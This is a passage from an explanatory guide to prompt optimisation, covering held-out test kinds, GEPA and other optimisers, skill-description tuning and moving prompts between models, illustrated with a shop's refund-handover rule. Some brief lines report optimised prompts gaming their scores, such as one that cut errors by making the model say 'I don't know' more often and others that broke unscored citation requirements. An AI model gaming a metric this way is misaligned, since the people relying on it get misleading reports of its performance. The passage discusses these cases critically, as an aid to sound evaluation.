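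In *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) automated the grouping of mistakes. They ran a model five times on a set of practice problems, then had a stronger model find the earliest mistake in each wrong solution and sort these mistakes into categories. They dropped any category that occurred in only one problem. The stronger model then wrote advice on the ten most frequent categories, with a right and a wrong example for each. GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 66.1% to 69.1%.

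Skipping the categories and having the model write advice straight from ten failed solutions lowered accuracy on two benchmarks by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Cutting each piece of advice to a sentence or two lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, so a general rule may still need some explanation. Dropping one-off failures makes sense for mathematics problems, but a single missed message about self-harm would deserve attention.

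A developer can also group failures well and still draw too narrow a conclusion from them. Double charges, failed codes and unwanted subscriptions are all mistaken charges. A trigger based on mistakes would cover all twelve messages but not one from a customer who writes "The coat I bought last week is $20 cheaper now. Can I have the difference?" Testing new wordings of the three known kinds of message would never reveal this gap.

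The developer can find it by setting aside every case of two kinds before starting, such as price drops and requests to refund a delivery fee. The invented figures below show what such a test can reveal.

| Version of the rule | Coverage, new wordings of the three known kinds | Coverage, two kinds held out whole | Near misses handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three original nouns | 40% | 45% | 10% |
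| The nouns plus the three failed cases | 94% | 48% | 14% |
| "If we charged the customer by mistake" added to the nouns | 92% | 60% | 12% |
| "If the customer wants to undo or reclaim all or part of a payment" | 93% | 88% | 13% |

The last three versions look equally good in the first column, and only the held-out kinds separate them.

If the developer knows of only a few kinds, each can take a turn as the held-out one. Somebody rewrites the rule from the other kinds, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every kind:

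coverage on a new kind ≈ (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K) / K

Here K is the number of kinds, and c₁ is a rule's coverage of the first kind when the rule was written without examples of that kind. A model should do the rewriting, in a new conversation each time, because a person can't forget the examples between turns. The estimate is imprecise when K is small. For example, if the results for five kinds are 95%, 90%, 85%, 30% and 90%, the average is 78%, with a standard error of about 12 points. Testing more messages of the same five kinds would hardly reduce that error.

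A held-out kind of case can also be used as a test only once. After the developer reads the rule's failures on it and changes the rule in response, it becomes one of the known kinds, so testing the next revision requires a new held-out kind.

### How automatic prompt optimisers work

An *automatic prompt optimiser* is a program that repeats the cycle of testing and rewriting without a person. Simple ones propose new wordings and look only at the scores. *Reflective* optimisers also have a model read the failed attempts and work out what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one of the best known, which works like this:

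1. It starts with a pool that contains only the original prompt.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a small batch of practice tasks.
3. A model receives the prompt, the transcripts, the scores and written feedback, such as which requirements an answer broke, and proposes a revised prompt.
4. The program runs the revision on the same batch. If the score improves, the revision joins the pool and the program scores it on a separate set of tasks.
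5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the highest average score on that separate set.

In the second step, GEPA picks a prompt at random from those with the top score on at least one task, favouring prompts that lead on many. In the shop's case, it might keep and later build on the version that best catches failed discount codes, even if that version does worse on double charges. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the program always revised the current best prompt.

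Optimisers give their rewriting models different instructions. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) tells the model to favour revising, merging or deleting instructions over adding broad new ones. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) requires the model to classify all failures before it writes anything and forbids it to copy test cases into the prompt. But it also tells the model to build up the prompt from round to round and lets it keep an addition that made no clear difference. Over many rounds, this could produce the same kind of growth as in *SAGE*.

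An optimiser improves only what its score measures. If the shop scored prompts on coverage alone, the winning prompt could be "Hand over every customer", so the score has to include near misses too.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested this problem with GEPA and two other optimisers, after publishing their study plan. On questions that draw on several documents, the new prompts raised the share of exactly correct answers by 21 to 34 points. Valid citations, which were not part of the score, fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Most of this loss occurred because the new prompts made the model reason before giving its structured answer, so many replies hit the 200-token limit before the answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, those failures disappeared and the remaining loss in content was below one point.

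### Two optimisers that check every requirement

Yang and colleagues tried to improve prompts that stated 19 requirements at once, which Llama-3.3-70B had trouble following. They first tested two existing optimisers. OpenAI's optimiser rewrites a prompt once without running it. COPRO proposes a series of prompts and has a model grade the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they follow the prompt. Neither helped consistently, so the researchers built two optimisers that measure each requirement separately.

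COPRO-R keeps COPRO's method of proposing prompts but changes the score:

1. A model proposes a new version of the prompt.
2. Llama answers 30 practice inputs with it.
3. A separate checker for each requirement tests every answer, even if the new prompt leaves that requirement out.
4. The average over all requirements becomes the prompt's score and guides the next proposal. After nine prompts, the best one wins.

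The second, called the Bayesian optimiser, leaves the wording alone and chooses which requirements to state:

1. It treats each requirement as a switch, on if the prompt states it and off if it doesn't. With 19 switches there are 2¹⁹ combinations, more than half a million.
2. It tries a combination and measures the average accuracy on all requirements, stated or not.
3. A statistical method compares the better combinations so far with the worse ones, and suggests a new one that resembles the better group.
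4. After nine trials, it keeps the best combination.

The table shows the average share of requirements that Llama met on new inputs.

| Optimiser | Explaining code | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
| Bayesian | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

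COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average and the Bayesian optimiser gained 3.8. The Bayesian optimiser's prompts were about 43% shorter. They most often left out format requirements and requirements from developers' own prompts, which models tend to meet anyway. COPRO-R's prompts put the requirements in a more logical order and merged related ones. Travel advice, the task with the visa and weather requirements, improved by less than a point with either method.

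Both optimisers need somebody to write the full list of requirements first. They can improve the wording of the shop's rule about double charges, or show that the assistant doesn't need the rule, but only if the developer has thought of double charges and written a checker for them. The tests used new inputs but the same requirements as the optimisation, so the gains don't show what would happen with an unnamed case.

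### Revising the description of a skill

Anthropic's skill-creator applies the same idea to the short description that an agent reads when deciding whether to open a skill. This is closer to revising a rule's trigger than what most optimisers do, because it tests only whether the model recognises that the skill applies. The Agent Skills website, which documents the skill format, describes the loop that the tool automates.

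The author writes roughly 20 realistic requests. Half should make the agent open the skill, and the rest should be near misses that don't require it. For a skill that analyses CSV files (simple tables stored as text), a request for the weather would be too easy a test, but a request for a script that loads a CSV file into a database is a good one. The tool runs each request three times. A request that should open the skill passes if the agent opens it in more than half of the runs.

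The tool uses about 60% of the requests to find failures and holds out the other 40%. In each round, usually up to five, Claude reads the failures and proposes a new description. The tool keeps the version that does best on the held-out requests, even if it isn't the last. The guide warns against adding keywords from failed requests and recommends finding the general category they belong to.

In the guide's example, "Process CSV files" becomes a description that lists tasks such as computing statistics and drawing charts, and covers requests that never mention "CSV" or "analysis". The new description also names Excel files, which could wrongly trigger the skill on one of the guide's own near misses, a request to update formulas in an Excel budget. An author who widens a description should therefore check the near misses again. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* reports better triggering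 on five of six public skills, but doesn't give the rates.

Eight held-out requests are too few to choose reliably among several versions. Suppose five descriptions are equally good and each passes any given request with a probability of 0.8. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes all eight is:

1 − (1 − 0.8⁸)⁵ ≈ 0.60

The author would then probably pick a description with a perfect score but a true pass rate of 80%. The guide's final step helps with this by suggesting that the author write five to ten new requests after choosing a description and test it on those.

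The split is also random, so it holds out individual requests rather than whole kinds of request. If the shop's developer split a set of messages that included four about double charges, both parts would probably contain some of the four. A description that only named double charges would then do well on the held-out part too. Keeping all messages of one kind in the same part would fix this.

### Do the gains reach new kinds of input?

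Improvements shrink a little even on new examples of familiar kinds. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found that 17 prompts changed by an optimiser raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones. Of the 19 prompts the optimiser returned, including two it had left unchanged, 16 contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmarks, so copying benchmark text was not the main reason for the difference.

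Less familiar inputs are a harder test. Agrawal and colleagues used IFBench, which checks whether models follow kinds of output requirements that were missing from the practice data. GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's score from 36.9% to 38.6% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 47.8% to 52.7%. On HotpotQA, where the practice and test questions were of the same kind, Qwen3-8B gained 20 points and GPT-4.1 Mini gained 31. Always revising the best prompt raised Qwen3-8B's HotpotQA score by 16 points but lowered its IFBench score to 30.4%. The two tasks differ in more than familiarity, but a developer who tested only on HotpotQA would have greatly overestimated the gains on IFBench.

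Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. They also optimised prompts on one set of arithmetic problems and tested them on two others. In 14 of 24 comparisons, prompts from an earlier optimiser called TextGrad did worse than a plain instruction to reason step by step. Their own method, which discards suggested edits that patch a single case and favours corrections that keep recurring, produced prompts that did worse than the plain instruction in only two comparisons. The test models were small, old and different from the one used to optimise the prompts, so the results mix the effect of new inputs with that of a new model.

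*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on chess puzzles. Four improved significantly with at least one prompt optimiser. But when three of those four played against a chess engine from ordinary opening positions, their moves were not significantly better than before optimisation. Every puzzle contains a winning tactic, unlike most positions in a game. A test set made only of failed messages differs from the shop's daily traffic in much the same way.

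### When the model changes

A prompt revised on one model contains corrections for that model's mistakes. Another model may make different mistakes, but the corrections sometimes still help. Prompts that GEPA tuned on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Other results on moving prompts between models are less encouraging. Lesort and colleagues moved the best prompt from each of seven models to the others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the seven other models worse. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving a prompt to another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that gains usually carried over but were smaller. *APO-DD* (2026) found that Gemma-4-12B did worse with some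 prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B than with the starting prompt.

Retuning the prompt for the new model doesn't always help either. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic changes produced a prompt clearly better than the old one. One optimiser reduced errors on the main test set by making the model say "I don't know" more often, but its prompts lowered accuracy on a second set.

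The shop's developer should therefore run the old prompt on the new model before changing anything, and compare the results message by message. Suppose that, of 50 customers who should be handed over, the new model hands over nine that the old one missed and misses four that the old one handed over. Coverage has risen by ten points, but if the models were equally good, the 13 changes would split nine to four or more unevenly about 27% of the time. The four new misses are still worth reading, because they may all be of one kind.

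Unstated requirements need testing too, since an update is more likely to reduce compliance with them than with stated ones. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping one stable list of everything the developer wants, checking all of it in the background, and deciding again for each model which items the prompt should state. Some providers update models without announcing it, so the checks should also run on a schedule.

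A new model may also make part of a prompt unnecessary. Anthropic distinguishes skills that help a model do something it can't do reliably from skills that record how a team wants its work done. Skills of the first sort can become redundant as models improve, and an author can probably remove one if a model passes the tests without it. A skill that records a team's preferences stays useful longer, because even a better model can't work without them. The refund rule contains both sorts of text. It has to state that only the shop's staff can return money, whichever model is used, but a line explaining that a double charge counts as a payment problem may have been necessary only for an older model.

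Anthropic's cut to the Claude Code prompt suggests that old prompts can contain many such lines, and keeping forceful ones can make a newer model apply a rule too widely. The developer can find out which lines matter by removing them one at a time and rerunning all the groups of tests. If nothing gets worse, the line should stay out while the developer tests the next one. Otherwise, two lines that do the same job would both look unnecessary, and deleting both could bring the old failure back. The messages about double charges should stay in the test set even after the line about them is gone, because the next model may need that line again.
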